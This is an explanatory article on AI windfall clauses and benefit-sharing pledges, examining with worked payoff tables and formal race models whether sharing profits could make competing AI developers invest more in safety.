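# Windfall clauses and benefit-sharing pledges as inducements for AI restraint

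## What is being promised, and why might it slow a race?

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to donate a rising share of any extraordinary profits it may earn in the future. The threshold usually suggested is annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year. In related pledges, a developer can promise to limit what its investors earn, give away shares, or let others use its AI systems.

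People favour such promises for two reasons that are easily confused. One is to spread wealth that might otherwise go to a few shareholders. The other is to slow a race, in which developers gain from being first and so are tempted to spend less time and money on safety. A rival that expects a share whoever wins has less reason to hurry and can more easily show restraint by slowing down, pausing, or adding safety work that delays its progress. A promise can spread wealth without slowing a race. If a company gives half its fortune to malaria prevention, it has spread wealth, but it would take separate evidence to show that any competitor slowed down because of the promise.

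### How racing wears away safety

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a race dynamic exists "when one project fears being overtaken by another". The fear can be mistaken. Bostrom's example is the Allies, who built the atomic bomb faster than they otherwise would have because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one.

A small example with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. Two equally able firms race to build a powerful AI system, and the first to succeed wins a prize worth 100. Each can work carefully or hurry. If both choose the same pace, each wins half the time. If only one hurries, it always wins. A hurried system, however, has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. The table shows what each firm receives on average, first when the winner keeps everything and then when the winner must give 40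 to the loser.

| | Winner keeps all 100 | Winner keeps 60, loser gets 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One hurries | 80 for the hurried firm, 0 for the careful one | 48 for the hurried firm, 32 for the careful one |
| Both hurry | 40 each | 40 each |

When the winner keeps everything, each firm does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if its rival is careful, and 40 instead of nothing if its rival hurries. Both firms therefore hurry, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had been careful. Hurrying also creates a one-in-five chance of a disaster that neither firm wanted.

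With 40 guaranteed to the loser, hurrying past a careful rival now brings 48, which is less than the 50 a firm expects if it stays careful too. But a firm that expects its rival to hurry still does better by hurrying (40 against 32), so each firm's best choice now depends on what it believes the other will do. In this example, the loser must get more than 37.5 for care to be the better choice against a careful rival, and only an even split makes care as good as haste against a hurrying one. If haste carried a 1% chance of disaster instead of 20%, the loser's share would have to be close to 50 to affect the choice.

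Bostrom used the term "risk ratchet" for a process in which one team takes more risk because it fears falling behind, its competitors do the same, and this continues until risk reaches its maximum. In the simple model he summarised, teams of equal ability end up spending nothing on safety, because the team with the fewest precautions wins. Large differences in ability reduce the pressure to take risks, since a little extra risk is then unlikely to change who wins, while each additional competitor increases it. One remedy he listed was giving teams "more of a stake in each other's success". Competitors who believe they will lose everything they care about by finishing second will take any risk to get ahead, but they invest more in safety when less depends on winning.

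In comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage called the model probably too simple to match reality. He argued that safety and speed may not trade off so neatly, because customers may reward ethical companies, and systems that work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful at all. Firms would then invest in safety out of self-interest, and there would be less corner-cutting for a guaranteed share for the loser to prevent. Brundage's 2019 paper with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield gives more support to the worry that competition leads firms to neglect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reports that the three identified legal and economic incentives for AI firms to cut corners on costly safety standards, and that they did not expect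 competition law alone to correct this.

### The forms of promise

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to donate profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the idea in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

A profit cap limits what investors may earn and sends everything above the limit to a nonprofit. OpenAI adopted one in 2019 that limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment.

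An equity pledge gives away shares in the company, so the recipient owns part of the business without having to wait for future profits. Companies outside AI have made such pledges before. When Google filed to go public in 2004, it announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation.

Competitors can also hold stakes in one another, which Bostrom called cross-investment, so a firm that loses the race still owns part of the winner.

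Finally, a developer or a state can promise access to AI systems instead of money. This comes closer to sharing power than the other forms do. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that their clause distributes profits but leaves control of advanced AI in private hands.

The forms differ in who receives the benefit, and this matters a lot in a race. In the example above, the 40 went to the losing firm, as it would through a stake in the winner. Suppose instead that the winner donates 40 to causes that neither firm cares about. Every figure in the first column of the table then shrinks by two-fifths. Against a careful rival, a firm gets 48 by hurrying and 30 by staying careful. Against a hurried rival, it gets 24 by hurrying and nothing by staying careful. Hurrying is still the better choice in both cases. A donation weakens the temptation to hurry only to the extent that the firms value what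 it pays for.

### Pledges that ask nothing and offers that ask for restraint

An unconditional pledge commits a firm to share its winnings whatever its rivals do. If such pledges affect a race, they do so by reducing the advantage of coming first. That advantage shrinks when every firm has pledged part of its winnings and the losers value what the winner gives.

A conditional offer is a promise to share with a rival only if that rival holds back. Because it rewards restraint directly, it can cost much less than an unconditional pledge. Suppose a leader, the developer that is ahead, and a laggard, the one that is behind, are again competing for 100. The leader works carefully and is sure to win if the laggard does the same. If the laggard hurries, it overtakes the leader half the time, but its system again carries a 20% chance of disaster. With no promise, the laggard expects 0 if it works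 carefully and 40 if it hurries. It therefore hurries, which lowers the leader's expected payoff from 100 to 50.

If the leader promises to pay the laggard whenever the leader wins, even if the laggard hurries, the laggard can hurry and still collect in the half of cases where the leader still wins. The payment would have to exceed 80 to make patience more attractive, which leaves the leader with less than 20, far worse than if it had promised nothing. If the laggard forfeits the payment by hurrying, anything above 40 is enough. With a payment of 45, the laggard gains 5 by waiting, the leader keeps 55 instead of the 50 it would have expected without the promise, and the one-in-ten chance of disaster disappears.

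The cheaper bargain is harder to arrange because someone must be able to tell whether the laggard held back, and the laggard must believe that the leader will pay once the race is over.

Bova and colleagues studied an arrangement that lies between the two, a clause that takes effect only when all competitors have signed it. Each firm can sign without fear of being the only one to give up part of its prize. For the clause to take effect, rivals must make the same promise to share, but they do not have to slow down.

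### Who is listening

Most pledges have several audiences, and rivals are often not the main one. O'Keefe and colleagues gave companies three reasons to sign a windfall clause. The first was goodwill among consumers. The second was recruitment, since many AI researchers seem to prefer socially responsible employers. The windfall clause report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. The third was lower political risk. Governments, including foreign ones, may be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that has already promised to share its fortune with their citizens.

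Competitors are not on that list of people to persuade. The report mentions them elsewhere as a danger to the signatory, because investors might prefer a firm with no such obligation. The more public-spirited companies would then be less likely to win an AI race.

A customer or a job applicant may be satisfied with evidence of good character, but a rival has to estimate, much as in the arithmetic above, how much it would receive after losing, what that would be worth to it, and whether it would arrive. A pledge can therefore bring a company all the goodwill it hoped for without changing its rival's calculation.

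### Where the idea came from

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom proposed that people working on AI adopt early a moral norm he called the common good principle, which allows people to build superintelligence only if they do it for everyone's benefit and in keeping with moral ideals that most people hold. He suggested that a firm could comply by promising that profits up to a very high ceiling, "say, a trillion dollars annually", would go to shareholders as usual and that anything above it would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral standard. That ceiling was a little under 2% of world output, which Bostrom put at about $60 trillion. He also suggested that a country could promise to share the excess if its economy ever exceeded, for example, 90% of world output.

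He gave a moral reason and a prudential reason for sharing. The moral reason is that whoever builds a superintelligence puts everyone on the planet at risk, so fairness requires at least that everyone get some of the gain. The prudential reason is that if everybody stands to benefit equally from any project's success, there is less reason to fight over who gets there first, and a project that can credibly signal its intention to share should attract more supporters and fewer enemies. The book also discusses a similar idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier proposed that a superintelligence carry out the idealised wishes of humanity as a whole, partly so that people would have no motive to fight over who programmed it.

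Bostrom added an argument from scale. The observable universe, if it is as empty as it looks, holds more than one vacant galaxy for each person alive, and most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Out of self-interest, they should therefore favour deals that guarantee everyone a small share. He saw two exceptions, in which a guaranteed share would be poor compensation for losing. People who care about rank can never all be satisfied, because only one of them can be the richest. Future technology might also let wealth buy a longer life or a better mind, and then a second fortune would be worth nearly as much as the first.

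Bostrom wanted to start early because nobody yet knew who would win, and a clear frontrunner would be harder to persuade, on grounds of self-interest, to share. Starting early also keeps the expected cost of the promise low. Bostrom noted that any given firm is so unlikely to reach a trillion dollars a year that the possibility ordinarily plays no role in the decisions of managers and investors. This is a problem for slowing a race, because a prospect too remote to affect a decision to sign is also too remote to affect a decision about safety. The promise can begin to influence a competitor only when the windfall looks attainable. Bova and colleagues likewise write that the clause matters to a firm's choices only once the firm believes that developing such an AI is plausible.

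Nobody developed the proposal for some years. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe, the 2020 report's lead author, explained that colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but were unsure whether company directors, who owe duties to shareholders, could lawfully make such a commitment. O'Keefe took up the legal question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that directors could, and the report grew from that work.

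O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly out of concern about extreme, perhaps unprecedented, concentration of AI-generated wealth. They also cited job losses, the turbulence of a rapid economic transition and the value of setting a norm of using AI for the common good. In a Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe came closest to arguing that the clause could slow a race, hypothesising that people and countries will be less likely to take destabilising actions if they have credible assurance of gaining from AI. Bova and colleagues developed that argument the following year by adding a windfall clause to an existing mathematical model of an AI race. In that model the clause can make developers more careful, a result they called "surprising" because the original proposal had aimed at equity.

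## How does a windfall clause work, and what would a firm owe?

A windfall clause is a contract between a signatory, the firm that makes the promise, and a distributor, the body that receives the money and spends it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues define a firm as any organisation that builds or uses AI systems capable of earning windfall profits, or is trying to, so even a nation or a university could sign. They concentrated on private companies, which led AI development and raised the legal question that O'Keefe had first looked into. Competitors are not parties to the contract, so a firm that loses the race to a signatory has no claim on the winner's money unless the distributor decides to give it some.

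OpenAI, an obvious candidate to sign, helped fund the research, along with the Open Philanthropy Project, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. O'Keefe disclosed in an endnote that OpenAI employed him. These ties may be relevant where the terms seem lenient to signatories.

### The payment schedule

What a signatory owes each year depends on its profits before income tax, added up across all its subsidiaries and expressed as a percentage of gross world product (GWP). The schedule below, from *The Windfall Clause*, is a sketch meant to show that a workable one was possible, and the final version was expected to differ. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

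| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Rate owed on profits within the bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profits equal 2% of GWP would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP. It would owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, which comes to 0.009% of GWP, and 20% of its profits above that, which comes to 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of the firm's profits.

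In the paper's other example, a signatory earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when GWP would be $268 trillion on an OECD forecast (both in 2010 dollars). The signatory owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. In total it owes $488.12 billion for the year, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, and keeps about $4.5 trillion before tax.

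The share of its total profits that a signatory gives away rises slowly. It is 0.9% when profits equal 1% of GWP and 18% when they equal 10%. In the previous section's two-firm example, care was the better choice against a careful rival only if the loser received more than 37.5% of the prize. Under this schedule, a signatory would give away that much only if its profits exceeded about a quarter of GWP, and the money would go to the distributor, not the loser.

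O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted any schedule to meet six criteria, including transparency, scale-sensitivity and adequacy. Transparency means that outsiders can easily work out what a firm owes, so the brackets resemble familiar tax brackets and a designated body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for gross world product (GWP). Scale-sensitivity means that payments keep pace with the world economy, since a profit that would look like a windfall today might look ordinary in a much larger economy. Adequacy means that payments are big enough to make a real difference to problems such as mass unemployment.

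A signatory should also pay small amounts before it earns a windfall (pre-windfall commitment). Early payments push the distributor to set up its procedures while little money is at stake, and they make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. Higher profits should always leave the firm with more money (incentive alignment). Otherwise it would have a reason to hold its profits down, for instance by buying equipment it does not need. The jump from a 1% rate to a 20% rate meets this condition, because the firm still keeps 80 cents of each additional dollar it earns above the threshold. Signatories should also be able to keep up with firms that have not signed (competitiveness).

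Adequacy and competitiveness conflict, since a firm cannot reinvest what it gives away. The schedule favours competitiveness until profits are enormous, so firms owe almost nothing while they are still racing. The reasoning is that a firm earning more than 1% of GWP is in no danger of being too weak to compete. At the 50% bracket, a firm with profits of 10% of GWP and an unusually high profit margin of 20% would have sales equal to half of world output and would face little competition.

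A windfall clause could be based on a firm's stock market value instead of its profits. Managers would find market value harder to push down without angering shareholders, but the firm might owe money in a year when it made none. The clause could also require payment in shares, or cap what each share can earn, much as OpenAI's profit cap did. Or it could require less from firms that are more likely to reach a windfall, so that signing costs every firm roughly the same in expectation. That would be fair to the frontrunner, but the firm most likely to beat its rivals would then promise them the least.

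### Which firms would owe anything

In 2018, gross world product (GWP) was about $85.8 trillion, so payments would have begun at annual profits of about $86 billion. Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP, and would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple, the next most profitable company, earned about $59.5 billion, or 0.07% of GWP, and would have owed nothing. "The Windfall Clause" found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of GWP.

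The threshold rises with the world economy, but a successful company's profits can rise much faster. If gross world product is $110 trillion, payments begin at $110 billion in profit, a little less than twice what Apple earned in 2018. A company that earned $150 billion would owe $400 million, and one that earned $300 billion would owe $1.9 billion. Neither would be near the $1.1 trillion at which the 20% rate begins. A technology company could therefore pass the first threshold and still owe only about as much, relative to its profits, as large American companies already give to charity, typically around 1% of pre-tax earnings.

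### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the distributor to spend effectively, resist capture by narrow interests, be seen as legitimate by the people it serves, and be acceptable to the firms. They sketched three versions, which could be combined.

A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that do the most good for the money. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also limit how much any one country received. Its charter could give an outside party the right to sue managers who neglected the fund's purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general are usually responsible for bringing such suits, but they have little incentive to do so.

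A Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. If the 2060 payment of $488 billion were split among ten billion people, each would get about $49 a year. That would mean much more to a poor family than to an AI executive, but GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has estimated that deworming and malaria prevention do more good per dollar than giving cash. The trustees could also invest the money, or offer to buy the firm or its assets, in which case part of the windfall would go back to the firm's investors.

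An AI for Good Fund would pay specialised teams, called pods, to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. One pod might work on health and another on infrastructure, and an oversight body would move money between them according to their results. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives could sit on that body.

All three would spend the money internationally. The authors counted this as an advantage over a national tax, since most of the revenue from a tax would stay in the countries that host the winning firms, which are probably rich already. The differences between the three sketches would matter little to a firm deciding how hard to race. The experts' fund would pay a losing firm nothing unless it ran a worthy project, and the trust would pay the losing firm's staff and shareholders the same $49 as everyone else. Only the AI for Good Fund might give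 losing firms a role, with seats on the oversight body and a part in the projects, but that would be worth much less to them than a share of the winner's profits.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

*The Windfall Clause* argues that a board should judge the promise by its expected cost when the firm signs. This also underpins the report's view that directors may lawfully sign. The report assumes that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and would otherwise owe nothing. If it succeeded, it would pay $488.12 billion every year forever. The report discounts future payments at 10% a year, roughly what internet software companies pay for capital, because a dollar due in four decades is worth far less than a dollar today.

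The endless series of payments has a present value of $64.9 billion, so a 1% chance of owing it has an expected cost of $649 million. The most generous corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. *The Windfall Clause* considers a 1% chance optimistic and concludes that the promise would cost about 60% more than Gilead gave.

The figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. The paper multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1, which discounts less. The table shows the cost under both methods for three chances of success, with everything else unchanged.

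| Chance of a windfall | Cost with the authors' discounting | Cost with the usual discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.65 billion | $1.08 billion |
| 5% | $3.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 20% | $13.0 billion | $21.6 billion |

The cost of signing depends even more on timing than on the odds of a windfall. If the same payments began 10 years after signing instead of 41, the paper's method would put the cost at $17 billion for a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall, 26 times its original estimate, and at about $340 billion for a firm with a 20% chance. The low estimate applies only to a firm that is unlikely to earn a windfall and far from earning one.

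For such a firm, the promise might not appear in the accounts. A commenter named Ramiro, replying to *FHI Report*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the proposal, reported asking some accountants about it. They thought a company would probably class the obligation as a remote contingent liability, which international accounting rules do not require it to disclose.

The clause might still deter investors. Larks, a commenter who had spent five years as an equity analyst, gave the example of a moderately risky project that returns 20% before tax. After a 25% corporate tax and the clause's top rate of 50%, which applies to profits above 10% of GWP, the project returns 5%, probably too little to be worth funding. In the 20% bracket, it would return 11%, so the deterrent would be smaller but not trivial. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent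 but thought its benefits probably outweighed the loss.

To keep signatories attractive to new investors, "The Windfall Clause" suggested that firms donate shares instead of cash and sell newcomers a class of shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. Larks doubted that paying in shares would help. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by issuing shares, and one that owes shares can spend $1 billion buying others back, so existing shareholders end up in the same financial position. O'Keefe replied that, according to later feedback, the best option was probably for the firm, when it signs, to issue shares that rank behind all others and are worth little at the time, and to place them in trust.

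### Why a firm might sign, and why it would have to sign early

The case for signing is that a firm could start to gain goodwill, easier recruitment and lower political risk as soon as it signs, while any large payment would come decades later, if at all. The evidence for goodwill is mixed. Some studies find that companies that spend more on social responsibility also do better financially, and *The Windfall Clause* describes a cycle in which a good reputation brings in money for more good works. But profitable companies may simply have more to give away, and the paper also cites a sceptic, the political scientist David Vogel.

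Recruitment may be the more persuasive motive in AI, where skilled researchers are scarce and some have shown that they care what their employer does. In 2018, staff at Google and Microsoft protested against work for the military and for immigration enforcement, and Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. None of the cited studies tested whether a promise about profits decades away would win over the same people.

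The political risk of windfall profits has a historical precedent. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, earned so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned the money down because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

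The paper argued that a windfall clause might protect a firm better than a gift made after the windfall, because a government that seized a company that had promised to share its profits with the whole world would anger other countries too. It also argued that a firm that reached a windfall without having signed might face immense political pressure for heavy taxes or expropriation, which could cost it more than the clause would. If the clause only replaced a tax, a signatory would get credit for generosity at no extra cost.

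That credit depends on people hearing about the promise, and publicity may create legal problems in some countries. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause under English law, advises developers and industry bodies not to publicise signatures loudly or encourage other developers to sign, because doing so might breach competition law. A firm that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill it hoped to gain by signing.

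O'Keefe and colleagues also considered whether signing might backfire by suggesting that a firm expected to become dominant. They argued that it should suggest the opposite, because directors must look after shareholders and should be less willing to give away part of a windfall the likelier it seems. A rival that accepted this reasoning would take a firm's signature as a sign that the firm did not expect to win soon. The signature would give the rival little reason to fear the firm less if the firm's prospects later improved.

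For the same reason, *The Windfall Clause*, like Bostrom's earlier work, argues for early signatures and warns that "the clock is ticking". By the rough estimates in the table above, if a firm's chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 20%, its expected cost of signing rises twentyfold, even if the expected date of the windfall doesn't change.

### Has anyone signed?

No major AI company signed a windfall clause in the first five years after it was proposed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AABoyles (2020) asked in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* whether any would do so by 2025. The combined forecast of 121 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025. No company is publicly known to have signed one since.

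The lack of signatories is hard to reconcile with the reasons *The Windfall Clause* gives for firms to sign. By its reasoning, signing would have cost least in those early years, and there were plans to promote the idea to OpenAI and to the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group. If the expected cost was close to that of an ordinary corporate giving programme, then either companies placed little value on the goodwill, or they thought their chances of a windfall were much better than 1%, or the idea never reached anyone with the power to sign. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Work on making the clause enforceable in more countries also slowed. *Towards a Worldwide, Watertight Windfall Clause*, a series of short studies of common-law countries outside the United States, was shelved in 2023 to make time for other research.

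## When does sharing the prize make firms safer, in theory?

In formal models of AI races, a promise to share the prize makes firms safer if the share is large and the losing firms value what the winner gives away. Shares on the scale of the 2020 payment schedule have a small effect. In some models, considerable danger remains even when nobody gains from winning.

### How the race model works

The model that Bova and colleagues extended comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Later authors usually cite the 2016 journal version.

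Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number representing how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no chance of disaster). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level affects the chance of disaster. If the winner chose 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

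Winning with an AI that works is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, each knows the other's, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, its score is 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. The laggard can beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. If it stays behind, it gets half the value of the prize whenever the leader avoids disaster, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8 instead, its score would drop to 0.5, and the laggard could win with a safety just under 0.5. Winning would then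 be worth almost 0.5 to the laggard and staying behind only 0.4, so it would overtake.

This leader can still win with a safety level of up to 0.6, which is its lead (0.3) divided by enmity (0.5). The same rule holds for any lead, up to the maximum safety of 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as enmity can take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all possible leads, with each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, the chance of disaster is e/μ − e²/(3μ²) if μ is at least e. Bova and colleagues took μ = 2 and e = 0.5 as a typical case, neither especially safe nor especially dangerous, which gives a 22.9% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance rises to 45.2%, because the top two are more often close in capability.

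Disaster also becomes more likely as teams learn more about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 18.8% if each team knows only its own, and 22.9% if everyone knows both. A team that knows it is just behind can see how much safety it must cut to get ahead, while a team that can't tell how it compares has little idea whether a small cut would change who wins. A pledge to share the prize can therefore reduce the risk only when teams have some of this knowledge.

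### What a pledge changes

Bova and colleagues added two numbers to the model. The pledged share, t, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, d, measures how little the firms value the causes that receive the money, on the same scale as enmity. A firm values a donation 80% as much as keeping the money if d is 0.2, and not at all if d is 1.

With a pledge, a safe win is worth 1 − td to the winner, because it loses part of the value of everything it donates. A safe win by a rival is worth (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d) to the loser. The gap between the two is e(1 − t), so it shrinks as the pledge grows. What matters to a firm is the gap as a fraction of what winning is worth, and this fraction takes the place of enmity in the original model:

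new enmity = e(1 − t) / (1 − td)

If the firms place no value on the donations (d = 1), the two brackets cancel and enmity stays at e, as the donation example in Section 1 suggests. With t = 0.5 and d = 0.2, enmity drops from 0.5 to 0.278, so a leader takes every precaution once its lead reaches 0.278 instead of 0.5.

The table below applies these formulas to two firms, with μ = 2 and e = 0.5. The paper does not report the resulting figures. A firm's expected payoff is its average payoff over winning and losing, before it knows which will happen.

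| Pledged share | Disaster risk, d = 0.2 | Expected payoff, d = 0.2 | Disaster risk, d = 0.5 | Expected payoff, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9% | 0.578 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 0.10 | 21.2% | 0.595 | 21.8% | 0.567 |
| 0.26 | 18.2% | 0.624 | 19.8% | 0.550 |
| 0.50 | 13.2% | 0.672 | 15.7% | 0.527 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.800 | 0% | 0.500 |

A share of 0.10 is roughly what the 2020 schedule would take from a firm whose profits equal 2% of GWP. That share lowers the risk by less than two percentage points, even for firms that value the donations highly. A share of 0.26 corresponds to profits of about 13% of GWP. The schedule could never reach the bottom row, because its top rate is 50% and the average share always stays below that. Bova and colleagues emphasised that a clause signed early can make disaster impossible and leave every firm better off, but this result requires firms to pledge the whole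 prize.

The effect also depends on firms caring about the causes their pledges fund. A donation enmity of 0.2 is a generous assumption for a company that answers to shareholders. With an enmity of 0.9, pledging half the prize would lower the risk only from 22.9% to 21.0%.

### When signing pays

With d = 0.2, firms gain from every pledge in the table because the disasters they avoid outweigh the winnings they give up. With d = 0.5, every pledge still makes the race safer but lowers each firm's expected payoff. A pledged share of 0.5, for example, lowers it from 0.578 to 0.527. These firms would refuse to sign, even though society would want them to.

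If firms pledge the entire prize, each takes full precautions and gets 1 − d, so a firm gains from signing if 1 − d exceeds the payoff it would expect without a clause. With two firms, the threshold is d = 0.42.

Bova and colleagues found that this limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, whether from stronger enmity, more competitors or a smaller role for skill. Firms that face a likely disaster have little to lose by giving the prize away. With five firms and the other numbers unchanged, each firm expects only 0.329 without a clause, so it would pledge everything even at a donation enmity of 0.67, when it would rather see a rival win and keep the money than see the money go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues warned policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get signatures, since negotiations might fail and leave everyone worse off.

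All of this assumes that every competitor signs, which is why Bova and colleagues' clause takes effect only once all have done so. We can use the payoffs in their model to calculate what would happen without that condition. If only one of the two firms pledges half the prize, with d = 0.2, the disaster risk falls to 18.5%, but the signatory expects a payoff of 0.574, slightly less than the 0.578 it would expect without any clause. Its rival expects 0.669. If the rival also signs, each expects 0.672.

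So the firm that goes first loses a little, and the second gains only a little by following. The all-or-nothing condition removes that loss, but it also lets a single firm that values the donations less than the others block the clause. A holdout becomes more likely as the number of firms grows.

### Pledges made after the lead is known

A firm might sign early and regret it once it knows that it is ahead. Bova and colleagues therefore worked out which pledges a leader would accept when everyone's capability is already public. If the leader's safety without a clause is s, it gains from a pledged share t that satisfies

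(2d − 1)/d² ≤ t ≤ (1 − s)/d

The upper limit keeps the leader from giving away more than full safety is worth to it. The lower limit matters only when d is above 0.5, because a small pledge then gives away more than the leader gains in safety.

If donation enmity is 0.5, a leader whose safety without a clause is 0.6 gains from any pledged share up to 0.8. Its best share is about 0.57, the smallest at which it takes every precaution, and this raises its payoff from 0.6 to 0.71. If donation enmity is 0.6, the leader gains only from shares between 0.56 and 0.67, and even the best of these raises its payoff only to 0.625. If donation enmity is above 0.625, the leader gains from no pledge. Laggards are easier to persuade, because in this model they gain from any clause that benefits the leader.

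Bova and colleagues concluded that firms would rarely want to withdraw from an early clause once they learned each other's capabilities, but in their own example the leader often would. A leader whose lead is at least 0.5 is already fully safe, so it gains nothing from a clause and loses part of the value of what it donates. With two firms and μ = 2, 56% of races have such a leader. If both firms have pledged half the prize at d = 0.2, the leader would prefer no clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.45, which happens in 60% of races. The paper's comparison of early and late clauses does not show this because it counts a fully safe leader as willing to sign at donation enmities up to 0.5, although by the condition above such a leader should accept no pledge.

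The leader would regret the pledge only mildly, since it gives up at most a tenth of the value of winning. If it did withdraw, safety would suffer little, because it wants to leave only when its lead is wide enough to make it at least 90% safe without a clause. The people who were supposed to receive the money would lose the most. The same clause can therefore hold when it is needed to slow a race but fail when it is needed to spread wealth.

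### What the model takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the winner pays. If all the firms instead think there is only an even chance that the winner will honour a pledge of half the prize, they will behave in this model as if the pledged share were 0.25. With d = 0.2, the disaster risk will then be 18.4% instead of 13.2%. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that a firm with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues replied that firms have a lot to gain from a clause and therefore a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit, but that incentive doesn't show that they can find one.

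In the model, every firm also gets zero if there is a disaster, however far behind it was. This would be realistic if a disaster destroyed the whole economy or led governments to ban the technology. If a disaster hurt mainly the firm that caused it, a laggard would have less reason to worry about the leader's precautions.

The model also leaves out windfall profits that come without danger. A company could earn enormous profits from ordinary AI products and owe money under the clause, but the payment would do nothing for safety. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The model assumes that firms know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, and that they choose once, with no chance to watch a rival and respond. More recent models relax these last two assumptions.

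### Does danger deter racing by itself?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger does not make firms hold back on their own, which leaves more for a pledge to do. In the paper's model, two players each decide whether to deploy an AI first. The first to deploy pays the cost of deployment. If the system is safe, the two players split its value. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same loss, whether they deployed or waited, so the loss cancels out when either player compares the two options.

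In a made-up example, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each player 100. If the loser gets nothing, a player does better by deploying first whenever the AI is worth more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value for that player only above 37.5, and for both players together only above 62.5. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this range, because it raises the value at which deployment is worthwhile but not the value at which players start to rush.

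Tan proposes giving the loser a share of the prize. The share that delays deployment until it benefits the two players jointly is x/(I + 2x), where x is each player's expected loss from disaster and I is the cost of deployment. Here x is 20 and I is 10, so the loser must get 40% of the value. If a disaster cost 1,000 instead of 100, the loser would need almost 49%. For very large disasters, the share approaches 50%.

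In the formula, the share goes to the losing player, as it would if that player owned a stake in the winner. Tan presents this as an argument for windfall clauses, but a windfall clause pays a distributor. If the winner gave the money to causes that neither player valued, it would have to give away 80% to get the same delay in this example.

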